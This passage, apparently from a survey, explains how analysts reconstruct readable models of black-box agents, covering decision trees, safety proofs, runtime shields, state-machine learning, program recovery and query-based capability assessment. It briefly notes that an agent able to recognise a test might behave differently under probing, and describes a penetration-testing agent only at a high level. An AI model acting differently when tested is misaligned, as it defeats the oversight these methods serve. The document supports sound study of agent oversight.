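TripleTree needs recorded rewards, which an outsider may not have. She could define her own, such as −1 for every collision. The value at each leaf would then show how soon and how often collisions followed, regardless of the agent's own objective.

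### Pruning by reward, and sloping boundaries

Pruning can be based on reward instead of prediction errors. Ringer and Tokic run the tree after each cut and keep the change only if it passes a "non-inferiority test". Here the test is a minimum reward, not the statistical comparison between treatments that the term refers to in medicine. Suppose the first tree earns a reward of 200, each cut may lower the reward by up to 5% of that, and the user will not accept less than 80% of it. If the current tree earns 185, the next cut must leave at least 175, and no cut may leave less than 160. The method records every cut it accepts, so a reader can see what was removed and how each cut changed the reward.

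The best pruning method tested first removes the nodes that the agent visits least often. On a version of the lunar lander task, the tree's average reward fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then recovered to 206 with 32. Some of this variation is probably noise, because rewards differ widely from run to run. Still, the 32-leaf tree earned 78% of the original network's reward and is much easier to read.

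This order of pruning, though, is close to the reverse of what a safety inspector needs, because the agent rarely uses its rules for emergencies. The test would keep such a rule if removing it visibly lowered the average reward, but an emergency that occurs once in 10,000 runs would hardly affect that average and might never come up in the test runs. Pruning by prediction error has a milder version of the same weakness, since it also gives little weight to rare cases.

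Another way to shrink a tree is to allow tests that combine features. Car B, for example, brakes when an obstacle is within 2v metres at speed v. On a graph of distance against speed, the boundary between braking and not braking is a sloping line. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate the line with a staircase, and each step requires more tests. An *oblique* tree needs only one test, whether distance minus twice the speed is below zero.

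*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses oblique questions to copy agents with continuous actions. Each leaf contains a short formula for the action rather than a fixed value. For example, the formula might increase the throttle with position. The method records the agent's behaviour, groups similar states so that common ones don't dominate, adds random variation and queries the agent for its action in each resulting state. It then grows the tree, merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula, and corrects the tree in DAgger-style rounds. For the weak car that must rock its way out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the original network.

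On nine control tasks, ORCAID generally gave smaller models than its rivals for similar performance. A lower average error did not always mean better performance, possibly because errors compound. In some tasks, reflecting one of the extracted rules left to right and making the agent follow it improved on the original network. This exposes the kind of lopsidedness that TripleTree found in the lunar lander. The evidence that people can read the rules is weaker, because it comes from six language models and no human participants. The models rated the rules more explainable than ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks.

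### Trees in safety proofs

A decision tree is easier to check mathematically than a neural network, so several groups in 2026 used trees to show that an agent is safe. Such a proof establishes different things depending on whether the tree is the agent, a copy of it, or a description of something else.

In *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), the decision tree is itself the agent. The program takes the set of all possible starting states, divides it according to the tree's questions so that each piece has a single action, and uses the equations of motion to work out where each piece goes next, repeating this for up to 200 steps. If a piece might enter an unsafe state, the program traces it back to an earlier point and trains the tree further from there. On the valley task, where "safe" means reaching the top of the hill in time from every starting position, this turned unsafe policies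 into safe ones in 53 of 60 runs. On pole balancing, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still well short of 200.

König and colleagues also found that a high reward is poor evidence of safety. None of the pole-balancing trees with close to the maximum reward passed the check for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the program slightly overestimates where the agent can go, but a pass is a proof of safety if the equations are right.

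In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of neural networks into decision trees. The networks are agents that steer five to seven simulated drones and exchange messages. Trees that used the raw observations matched the networks only 78.2% of the time. Trees that could choose from 50 hand-designed features matched them 97.9% of the time, which supports Bewley and colleagues' point about representation on policies that were actually learned. But each tree had about 1,800 leaves. Farooq and Iqbal then used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of specified events, and put the chance of a collision at 0.3%, below their limit of 1%.

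That calculation applies to the trees and to a simplified model of the other drones. To show that it also holds for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal compared it with a simulation of them. With seven drones, the calculation gave an upper estimate of 0.41% and the simulation gave 0.38%. The agreement is impressive, but the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which is ordinary testing and could have produced the 0.38% without any trees. The trees are mainly useful for showing which features matter, such as the distance to the nearest target.

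A tree small enough to read may copy the agent's policy less accurately than a larger one. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) reduced a network that reconfigures a power grid to a tree with 100 leaves. The tree first tests how one particular element is connected, which a grid engineer could understand at once. But it chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, so an engineer using it to predict the network would be wrong about one time in five.

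*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to describe a *shield*, a runtime monitor that blocks actions with too high a risk. One tree sorts situations by danger, and another shows which actions the shield allows in a given group of situations. For a three-lane motorway, a shield with 232,216 table entries became a tree of 57 nodes for the danger levels, with further trees averaging about 45 nodes. A driver could learn from these trees that the shield forbids changing lanes when another car is alongside, but not which of the permitted actions the agent will take, because the agent's own network remains opaque.

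These methods require very different kinds of access:

| Method | What it needs | Behaviour alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable imitation learning (Bewley and colleagues) | Recorded states and actions | Yes |
| TripleTree (Bewley and Lawry) | Recorded states, actions and rewards | Yes, plus rewards |
| DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | The agent's answers in states the copy reaches | Yes, with queries |
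| ORCAID (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) | The agent's answers in chosen states, and a simulator | Yes, with queries |
| Pruning by reward (Ringer and Tokic) | Recorded states and actions, a simulator and rewards | Yes, plus simulator and rewards |
| VIPER (Bastani and colleagues) | Queries, and Q-values or action probabilities | No |
| Drone verification (Farooq and Iqbal) | Runs of the networks, and part of each network | No |
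| VESPA (König and colleagues) | The agent's own tree and the equations of motion | No |
| Shield explanation (Rieder and colleagues) | A model of the environment and a safety rule | Does not model the agent |

An accident investigator whose log includes the full state could use interpretable imitation learning, though one drive would rarely cover enough different situations. A haulage firm that can run its vehicle's software in a simulator could also query the software and correct the copy where its behaviour diverges. Either would need the developer's help to use VIPER on most deployed agents.

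## Learning state machines and programs from recorded runs

A decision tree that reads only the current situation cannot copy an agent whose choice depends on what happened earlier, such as the car that remembers a pedestrian now hidden behind a van. In the recordings, the same picture of the van sometimes comes with "brake" and sometimes with "drive on", and the tree can only predict whichever is more common. An analyst could add the previous frame as a feature, but that helps only if the pedestrian disappeared one frame ago. If the car keeps braking until the pavement is visibly empty, no fixed number of earlier frames is enough.

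### Machines with a memory

A *finite-state machine* is a model of an agent with a limited memory. It has a finite list of internal states, one of which is the starting state. These are conditions of the agent, not of the road. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describe such an agent with two rules. Writing m for the internal state, o for what the agent observes and a for its action, they are

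$m_t = u(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_t \sim \pi(m_t)$

The rule u updates the memory after each observation, and the policy π chooses an action from the memory alone.

A simple braking controller needs only two internal states, "driving" and "braking". Each camera frame shows a pedestrian (P), only a van (V) or an empty pavement (E). P switches the controller to braking and E switches it to driving. V leaves the state unchanged, so the car keeps braking if the van hides the pedestrian. Anyone can draw this machine as two circles joined by arrows and trace its behaviour by hand.

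### Angluin's algorithm

The standard algorithm for learning such a machine by active querying is L*, from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the algorithm chooses a sequence of inputs and observes what the agent does at the end. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete machine and receives either "yes" or a *counterexample*, a sequence of inputs on which the proposed machine and the agent differ.

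The version in the University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* keeps two lists. *Access words* are input sequences that lead to different internal states, and *test words* are endings that reveal the difference between states. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the empty sequence on both lists.
2. Extend every access word by each possible input. Query each result, followed by each test word.
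3. If an extension behaves differently from every access word, it has reached a new internal state. Add it to the access words and go back to step 2.
4. Once no extension is new, draw the machine. Each access word is a state, and the extensions show where each input leads.
5. Make an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, use that to find a new access word and a new test word, and go back to step 2.

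For the braking controller, seven membership queries are enough:

| Frames shown | Is the car braking afterwards? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| P | Yes |
| V | No |
| E | No |
| P, P | Yes |
| P, V | Yes |
| P, E | No |

After P the car brakes, which it did not do at the start, so P leads to a new state. From the starting state, V and E lead back to the same state. Extending P by one more frame reveals no new state, because the car is either still braking or driving again. The algorithm therefore builds a machine with two states, in which V never changes the state. The machine is correct, so the equivalence query returns "yes".

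The number of queries grows fairly slowly with the size of the machine. For a machine with m states and k possible inputs, L* makes at most m equivalence queries and about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample.

### Why the equivalence query is the hard part

With a real agent, nobody has the correct machine to compare with the proposal, so an analyst can only run more tests. Suppose the controller releases the brake after ten V frames in a row, which is one second at ten frames a second. All seven answers in the table would stay the same, and L* would propose the same two-state machine. The true machine has eleven states, one for driving and ten for counting the frames since the pedestrian was last in view. The shortest sequence that exposes the difference is P followed by ten V frames. A random sequence of eleven frames has a 1 in 3¹¹,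 or 1 in 177,147, chance of being that one.

If somebody found the sequence, L* could use it to extend the machine. Nine V frames after P leave the car braking, but nine V frames after "P, V" do not. So "P, V" becomes a new access word and "nine V frames" a new test word. Each further counterexample adds at least one more state, and L* would need at most about 520 membership queries to find all eleven states. Building the machine takes little work compared with finding out that the current one is wrong.

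Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, suggested replacing each equivalence query with random tests. In place of the i-th query, the algorithm runs

$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$

tests and accepts the machine if it passes them all. The chance of ending up with a machine that is wrong on a fraction ε or more of such sequences is then at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first equivalence query takes 369 tests. The two-state machine would almost certainly pass, and rightly so, since it is wrong on far fewer than 1% of random sequences. But a van can easily hide someone for a second on a real street. As with the 3/n bound on failure rates, the guarantee applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. A known limit on the number of states would make a conclusive set of tests possible, though Edward Moore showed in 1956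 that the effort can grow exponentially.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle used L* to model a simulated human driver, with the aim of designing automation that works safely alongside a human driver. They approximated equivalence queries by running many random input sequences. They preferred querying to recording because logs may be missing rare actions that matter for safety. Because a finite machine can only approximate the simulated driver, their method tests the resulting automation against the full simulation.

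L* also requires that the analyst can reset the agent before each query and that the agent gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated. A driving policy in a simulator may meet both conditions, but a language-model agent that picks its words partly at random does not meet the second.

### Merging states in recorded runs

An accident investigator or other passive observer can't query the agent, but can use *Alergia*, a family of algorithms that need only recorded runs and work even when the agent behaves randomly. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended Alergia to systems that respond to inputs.

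Their version arranges the runs in a tree. Two runs share a branch for as long as they are identical, and each branch records how many runs took it. Starting from the root, the algorithm compares each node with the states it has already accepted. It merges the node with one of those states if what follows them is similar, and otherwise makes the node a new state. For the braking controller, the node reached by "P, V" merges with the node reached by P, because the car brakes at both and responds to later frames in the same way. The node reached by V alone merges with the start. This gives the two-state machine, including its memory, without any queries.

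To decide whether two nodes are alike, the algorithm compares how often each output followed a given input. Suppose the input occurred n₁ times at one node and n₂ times at the other, and a particular output followed f₁ and f₂ times. The nodes pass if

$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$

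for every input and output, and if the nodes that follow them pass as well. The analyst sets ε. With ε = 0.05 and 20 examples at each node, the right-hand side is 0.61, so the algorithm could merge a node where the car brakes 30% of the time with one where it brakes 90% of the time. With 2,000 examples at each node, it would separate them if the difference were more than about six percentage points.

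Mao and colleagues say that two nodes are compatible if there is no evidence against it. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) describes this comparison of nodes as the step that controls how far the model generalises beyond its data. The default is dangerous for a safety inspector because it can make the car look safer than it is. If no recording contains ten V frames in a row, nothing separates P from "P, V", and Alergia returns the machine that brakes for as long as the van blocks the view. That machine is easy to read and agrees with every recording, but it doesn't show that the car will start moving again after one second.

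According to *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022), the learned model converges to the correct one as data accumulates, if ε changes suitably with the amount of data. But Mao and colleagues assume that every input keeps occurring in the data, which a passive observer cannot arrange. Knowledge of the system can partly make up for missing data. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes a current software tool for state merging, gives the example of a car with an alarm. The analyst works out the car's physical state from the recorded lock and door actions and prevents the algorithm from merging nodes where that state differs.

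### Turning an agent's logs into a chain

Logs from language-model agents are free text, so two runs rarely match word for word. A tree built from the raw logs would branch immediately and leave Alergia almost nothing to merge. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to replace the text with categories before running Alergia.

The language model labels the runs in three stages. It first reads all the runs on a task and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results. It then combines categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it goes through each run again and labels every step with an action category and a result category, such as "run the tests" and "error found" for a coding agent. Alergia then turns the labelled runs into a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another.

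They tried the method on a security-testing agent whose task was to gain full control of a practice computer with a deliberate weakness. The agent made 20 attempts on each of 12 such computers, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

On one task, the chain showed that the agent usually began by gathering information. After one common opening step, it often issued a malformed command, which someone reading a single log might dismiss as a one-off slip. Once the agent had found the information it needed, it finished immediately 30% of the time and otherwise explored further first. Every recorded path on that task eventually succeeded, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the wasted steps. The researchers could not tell why the agent took them.

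Some of the chains were too large to read easily. The researchers reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest routes to success and removing loops. They reduced another from 41 states to 7 by keeping the most probable moves and merging each group of states that led back to one another, but this hid one step that mattered for success. Both reductions also discard failures and unusual routes, which may be what a safety inspector is looking for, so she would have reason to go back to the full chain.

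The labels limit what any chain can show. If the labelling model puts "edit a file" and "delete a file" into one category, "change a file", the chain cannot show that the agent deletes files after a failed test. If the categories are too fine, few steps match and the chain is little more than a list of the original runs. Some labels also require judgement, such as whether a result was useful to the agent, so a different labeller could produce a different chain from the same logs. An inspector would need to check a sample of the labels against the raw text.

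Each state in the chain combines an action with its result, so the probabilities describe the agent and the computer together. If the computer responded differently, the chain would change even if the agent's policy did not. Twenty runs is also a small sample. An action that the agent takes in one run out of a hundred has an 82% chance of being absent from all twenty.

When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the chains to suggest one step at a time to a much smaller language model, the model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, up from 1 of 60. This is better evidence that the chains record how to do the tasks than that they record how the original agent chooses its actions. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the chains.

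### Writing the agent's routine as code

A program can include everything in a finite-state machine, along with arithmetic, lists and loops. It can also describe behaviour that is awkward to explain by a goal. Suppose a car waits at a red light on an empty street at three in the morning. If its goal were to arrive soon without a collision, and it chose the best means, we would expect it to drive on. A program can state the routine in one line, "wait for green, then go", and an exception in another, "but pull forward if an ambulance is behind". We could add a reward for waiting at red lights to the goal, but that would only restate the routine.

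Jha and colleagues make a similar point about people. To predict what someone at a crossing will do next, it is enough to know how people use crossings, without working out where this person is going or what they believe. The researchers' method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of an agent's observations and actions and has it write many short Python programs that might have produced them. It then weights each program λ by how well it fits the history h:

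$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$

The action that a program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six actions and ε = 0.1, each correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 to the program's weight, and each wrong one contributes 0.02. If two programs start with equal weight, and one gets 19 of 20 recorded actions right while the other gets 17, the first ends up with 45², or about 2,000, times the weight of the second. A single wrong prediction doesn't eliminate a program, which is useful when the agent is a person who sometimes presses the wrong key.

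In a grid world where agents move coloured blocks, the method predicted the actions of ten hand-written agents better than did a neural network trained to imitate them, a method that infers goals and beliefs, and a language model that guessed the next action directly. It also predicted human players about as well as other people did. People were much better than the method at anticipating some behaviour, such as a clockwise patrol or moving every pink block to a corner. When an agent moved to a new map, the programs inferred on the old one still predicted it better than the other methods did, though less accurately than before.

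The researchers also varied how strictly the programs had to be state machines. A strict form worked as well as any for the hand-written agents, which were state machines, while a looser form worked best for human players. The strict form was significantly worse than free-form code for language-model agents doing household chores in a simulator. A small state machine is therefore probably the wrong model for many software agents, even if it is the easiest to read.

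ROTE predicts with a weighted mixture of programs. This is sensible for a robot that has to anticipate someone's next move, but an inspector would have to read several programs whose predictions conflict.

### RevengeBench and the hidden programs

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) sets the harder task of recovering one complete program. Its 75 hidden targets are programs that language models wrote for coding tournaments, the 15 strongest from each of five games. They range from 29 to 443 lines of code. In BattleSnake, a snake picks one of four directions each turn. Halite and RobotRumble involve commanding many units at once, RoboCode is a tank battle with continuous controls, and the fifth game is poker.

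Twelve language models tried to reconstruct the targets. In each of five rounds, a model received records of the target playing 20 opponents and a list of the situations in which its current program and the target chose differently. It had 30 steps to analyse the records and revise its program. It could also write up to five *probes*, opponents meant to draw out informative behaviour, but it could not directly place the target in a chosen situation.

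The score depends on the *action distance* d between the program's action and the target's, which runs from 0 for identical actions to 1. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. In poker, folding when the target bets also counts as 1, but a player with 1,000 chips who bets 90 when the target bets 100 is only about 0.015 away. Averaging d over the situations that the target meets in new games gives D, and the recovery score is

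$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$

where D₀ is the distance of the simple starting program that every model received and D_min is the best distance that the model reached in any round. A score of 72% therefore means that the model removed 72% of the starting program's error. It does not mean that the reconstruction is right 72% of the time.

Scores ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. Rahmani and colleagues define full recovery as at least 99% of the distance, and no model achieved it on more than 7 of the 75 targets. Better tools and more computation helped considerably. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex coding tool with high reasoning effort, averaged 83%. Later models may well do better.

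The distances themselves are more informative than the percentages:

| Game | Best of five other programs | GPT-5, watching only | GPT-5, with probes | GPT-5.5, Codex, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Halite | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Poker | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| RoboCode | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| RobotRumble | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

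The distances in the first column involve no learning. For each target, the researchers drew five other programs at random from the same game and kept the closest. In RoboCode, this gave a distance of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5's reconstruction. GPT-5's 73% recovery score for the game makes its result look much more impressive because the starting program was so far from the targets.

### How much probing helped

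The researchers ran four of the models with and without probes to measure the value of active querying. Probing reduced the distance in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but the average reduction was only 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved the most, by an average of 0.052, and it improved in all five games. GPT-5 improved by an average of 0.013. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4-mini improved by almost nothing on average, and GPT-5.4-mini did worse in BattleSnake with probes (0.32) than without (0.21).

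Probe quality seems to explain part of this. GPT-5 wrote a cautious BattleSnake opponent that would survive long enough to lead the target into more varied situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Some models also wasted probes on code that crashed. Chance may also explain some of the differences, because most models attempted each target only once and results in three of the games vary a lot between runs.

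Querying could add more in other settings. These probes could influence the target only through an opponent's moves, whereas an inspector with a driving simulator can place a car directly at an empty junction. The gain was also small because the models had already learned a lot from watching alone and were scored on the kind of game they had watched. Querying would probably matter more if the score gave extra weight to rare situations.

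### What a 72% recovery is worth in a safety review

GPT-5's reconstructions in BattleSnake chose a different move from the target 15% of the time. An equally accurate model of a driving agent that makes ten decisions a second would disagree with the agent an average of 1.5 times a second. Finding no dangerous rule in such a model is therefore not a good enough reason to approve a vehicle.

A reconstruction could score much higher and still omit a safety-critical behaviour. Suppose an agent brakes in an emergency once in every 1,000 decisions, and a reconstruction copies everything except the emergency braking. Its distance is 0.001. If the starting program's distance was 0.5, the reconstruction has closed 99.8% of the gap and counts as fully recovered. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare situations may matter far more than the average suggests, and that different programs can behave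 almost identically in any limited set of games.

A partial recovery is more useful as a source of suspicions. The researchers also had language models write opponents to beat the targets. The models won more often with the recovered program than with the rules alone, though less often than with the target's real code. These targets were among the best recovered, but even their imperfect reconstructions were evidently accurate enough to exploit. A safety reviewer could use recovered code in much the same way. If it includes a line that releases the brake after ten frames, she can check the real agent for that behaviour with a single run. She can conclude very little from the absence of such a line, because the recovery is only partial.

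She should also expect lower scores on many real agents. The hidden targets were programs of at most a few hundred lines, so each had a short, accurate description, whereas a neural network trained by trial and error may have none. Language models also wrote the targets, which may have made them easier for other language models to guess. Finally, the targets did not change their behaviour in response to probes, whereas an agent that can recognise a test might.

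A reviewer would learn more from the list of disagreements that each model received between rounds than from the final percentage. A hundred disagreements about which of two clear lanes to take may be harmless, while a single one about whether to brake for a pedestrian would be a reason to stop and test the car.

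## Questioning an agent to learn what its actions require and achieve

Someone deciding whether to use a delivery robot may care less about how it makes decisions than about what it can do, under what conditions, and with what results. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, imagine a customer who wants groceries delivered. If she were hiring a person, she could ask whether he would carry chilled food in an ordinary bag, and in summer a "yes" would worry her. Their *agent-assessment module* is a program that generates a series of test questions for a machine and builds a readable model of it from the answers.

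### What the module needs and what it returns

The user supplies a vocabulary of yes-or-no facts, such as "package p is at location l", and defines each one so that a computer can check it in a simulator. The agent supplies a list of its actions, such as "load package p into truck t at location l". The list includes only each action's name and the objects it involves, not what the action does. The module also needs a simulator in which the agent can act.

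A query consists of a starting situation and a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions. The agent carries out the plan in the simulator until it finishes or gets stuck. The answer is the number of steps it completed and the facts that hold at the end. The agent doesn't have to understand the user's vocabulary or explain anything.

Questioning the agent produces an *action model*, which lists each action's *preconditions* (the facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and *effects* (the facts it makes true or false). For example, loading a package into a truck requires both to be at the same location. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer at that location.

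Even a tiny agent has a vast number of possible models. An action may require a given fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may also make the fact true, make it false, or leave it alone. That gives nine combinations, but two are redundant, because an action that requires a fact to be true cannot also make it true, and likewise for false. With seven combinations for each pair of an action and a fact, an agent with two actions and five facts has

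$7^{2 \times 5} \approx 2.8 \times 10^8$

possible models, which is far too many to test one at a time.

### How a planner finds the next question

The module avoids this by working with partial models, which leave most entries blank. It fills in the blanks as follows:

1. Start with an empty model.
2. Choose a blank, such as whether loading requires the package to be at the location. Make three versions of the model, in which the package must be there, must not be there, or can be anywhere.
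3. Take two of the versions and find a plan for which they predict different results.
4. Have the agent carry out the plan, and discard any version that its success contradicts.
5. Repeat with the other pairs, then move on to the next blank.

Step 3 uses a *planner*, a standard program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The module gives it an artificial problem in which every action takes place in both versions of the model at once. The goal is to reach a point where an action is possible in one version but not in the other, or where it is possible in both but leads to different facts. Verma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution exactly when some plan distinguishes the two versions.

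Discarding a partial model also removes every complete model that contains the same wrong entry. Each discarded partial model rules out three at the next stage, nine at the one after, and so on.

In the researchers' delivery example, the module is considering two partial models of loading. Both require the truck to be at the depot, and both have the package end up in the truck. Model 1 also requires the package to be at the depot beforehand, while Model 2 leaves that out. Neither includes the fact that loading removes the package from the depot. If we read the models literally, they make these predictions:

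| Query | Model 1 | Model 2 | Real agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package at the depot, load it once | Works, package still at depot | Works, package still at depot | Works, package no longer at depot |
| Package at the depot, load it twice | Both loads work | Both loads work | Only the first load works |
| Package elsewhere, load it once | Fails | Works | Fails |

Asking the agent to load the same package into a truck twice is informative, though few people would think of it. The agent completes the first step and stops, with the truck at the depot and the package inside it. Both models are therefore missing an effect of loading. The final facts no longer list the package at the depot, so the missing effect is that loading removes it from there.

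The last query in the table distinguishes the two models. If the agent fails, that alone does not rule out Model 2, because the failure might be due to another requirement that the module has not yet accounted for. A success is easier to interpret because it shows that every requirement was met. After a failure, the module therefore looks for a similar situation in which the agent can load, and tests the facts that differ one at a time to see which matter.

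### How many questions it takes

Verma and colleagues tested the module on agents that used ten standard models from a planning competition, which they hid from the module. The averages over ten runs for four of these are:

| Test domain | Actions | Facts in the vocabulary | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Logistics | 6 | 18 | 68 |
| Rovers | 9 | 82 | 370 |
| Freecell | 10 | 100 | 535 |

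The same calculation gives up to 7¹⁵, or nearly five trillion, possible models for Gripper and up to about 10⁸⁴⁵ for Freecell. Freecell was also the slowest, at 2.24 seconds per query, so questioning that agent took about 20 minutes. The other domains averaged less than 25 milliseconds per query.

FAMA, a method that learns action models from recorded runs, sometimes got close to the right model sooner than the module did, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more data came in, which made it hard to know when to stop. The comparison was a little unfair to FAMA, because its recordings were random sequences of three actions, whereas the module chose its own.

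The module also recovered the correct models of two agents that reported their situation as a picture. It needed 201 queries for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and 252 for a game with locked doors. The researchers first had to write a program for each fact that could recognise it in the picture.

These results show that the algorithm works when an agent fits the format. They provide little evidence about how many real agents fit it, because the underlying models of all the test agents were already in that format.

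### What the guarantee depends on

Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own, meaning that the model and the agent give the same result for every plan. Unlike L*, the module doesn't need an equivalence query for this guarantee, because the format fixes the list of blanks in advance and the module is finished when none remain. But the format may not be able to describe the agent. For example, it can't represent a controller that internally counts ten camera frames before releasing the brake unless the user's vocabulary includes the count.

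The simulator must be accurate, because any error in it carries over into the model. The researchers acknowledge that the model is correct only "as per the simulations". For example, if a simulated truck can lift any weight, the model will contain no weight limit.

The vocabulary must also cover every property that affects whether an action succeeds. Suppose the real limit is 20 kilograms and the simulator includes it, but the user has no word for weight. If the test packages vary in weight, the agent will succeed with some and fail with others in situations that look identical to the module, which at least shows that something is wrong. If all the test packages are light, the module will return an incorrect model with no warning.

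Finally, the agent must be expressible in this form. Each action's preconditions must be a list of facts that all have to hold, and the action must have the same effects every time. This rules out a precondition such as "the package is light or the lift is working". Numerical conditions are also hard to express. Car B, for example, brakes when an obstacle is within 2v metres. To express this rule, the user would have to supply a fact such as "the obstacle is less than two seconds away", and a user who thought of that would already have guessed most of the rule.

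### The queries as experiments

The module can choose the agent's starting situation, which gives it an advantage over any method that relies on observation alone. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) give the example of a robot that has only ever delivered blue crates. A program that learned from the robot's records might conclude that a crate must be blue to be delivered. The module can test this by putting a red crate in front of the robot.

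Verma and Srivastava show that the models learned by questioning an agent are causal in a formal sense. Changing the starting facts reveals an action's preconditions, and making the agent take the action reveals its effects. Sometimes one fact can't be changed alone. Moving a package away from the depot, for instance, also puts it somewhere else. They allow for such changes, which they call "soft" interventions. Their analysis covers only agents that see the whole situation, don't change over time, and get the same result from the same action.

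### Actions with uncertain results

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to actions with several possible outcomes. In its example, a café robot picks up an item from a table. The robot must have a free arm and some charge, and must be at the same place as the item. In 70% of attempts it ends up holding the item, in 20% it runs out of charge, and in 10% nothing changes.

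The queries for such a robot are small policies rather than fixed plans, because a plan's second step may make no sense if the first one fails. An example is "if your arm is empty, pick up an item; if you are holding one, take it to the dishwasher". The agent carries out each policy several times (five in the experiments).

Probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the method ignores them at first. It finds each action's preconditions and possible outcomes by discarding models, much as before. It then estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurs. If the robot ended up holding the item in 140 of 200 attempts, the estimate is 0.7.

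These estimates approach the true values as the number of attempts grows, if the vocabulary is complete and, in at least one situation, all the outcomes look different from each other. For example, if a robot sometimes knocks over a cup, somebody has to test it with the cup upright, because when the cup is already on its side, that outcome looks the same as doing nothing. Rare outcomes are a greater concern for safety, because the model omits any outcome that never appears in the attempts.

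Verma and colleagues tested the method on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and a lift controller. On all but the café robot, they compared it with GLIB, which explores by setting distant goals and recording what happens on the way. The new method needed at most 4% as many samples as the better version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which GLIB levelled off. GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot, which has only two actions, one of which always has the same result. The learned models also remained accurate in settings with more objects than those used in training.

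### From actions to capabilities

A user may learn very little from a correct action model. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent's actions are keystrokes. A user who knew everything each key does would still not know whether the agent can defeat the monster Ganon, because that depends on how well the agent chooses its keystrokes.

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) define a *capability* as something an agent can bring about by its own planning or policy. Their program gives the agent random tasks, records its behaviour, and translates the recordings into the user's vocabulary. Each change that appears in the translation becomes a candidate capability. One candidate is roughly that a player next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is dead.

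To find the exact conditions, the program now queries the agent with a series of *waypoints*, or situations to reach in order, instead of a sequence of keystrokes. The agent tries to reach each one in its own way, and the program discards any description that the agent's success or failure contradicts.

The guarantee for this method also requires *local connectivity*, which means that if two detailed situations look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent must be able to get from either to the other. This fails, for example, if a robot cannot recharge and the vocabulary does not mention its battery, because the robot would look the same with a flat battery as with a charged one.

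The program worked on four simple games, with agents that searched for a route and agents that followed a hand-written policy. None of the agents had a learned policy. It usually needed more queries for the policy agents, because many of the waypoints did not lie on any path their policy would take. In a user study, people found the capability descriptions easier to reason with than the keystrokes.

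The researchers point out that a company could provide simulator access for this kind of assessment while keeping its software secret. Such access would have been useful in the dispute over Tesla's approval in the Netherlands, where outsiders had neither the software nor the test results.

### Checking again after an update

An update can make any of these models wrong. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a rover that could collect rock samples with its battery half full but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who do not know this will keep sending it out with too little charge to collect anything.

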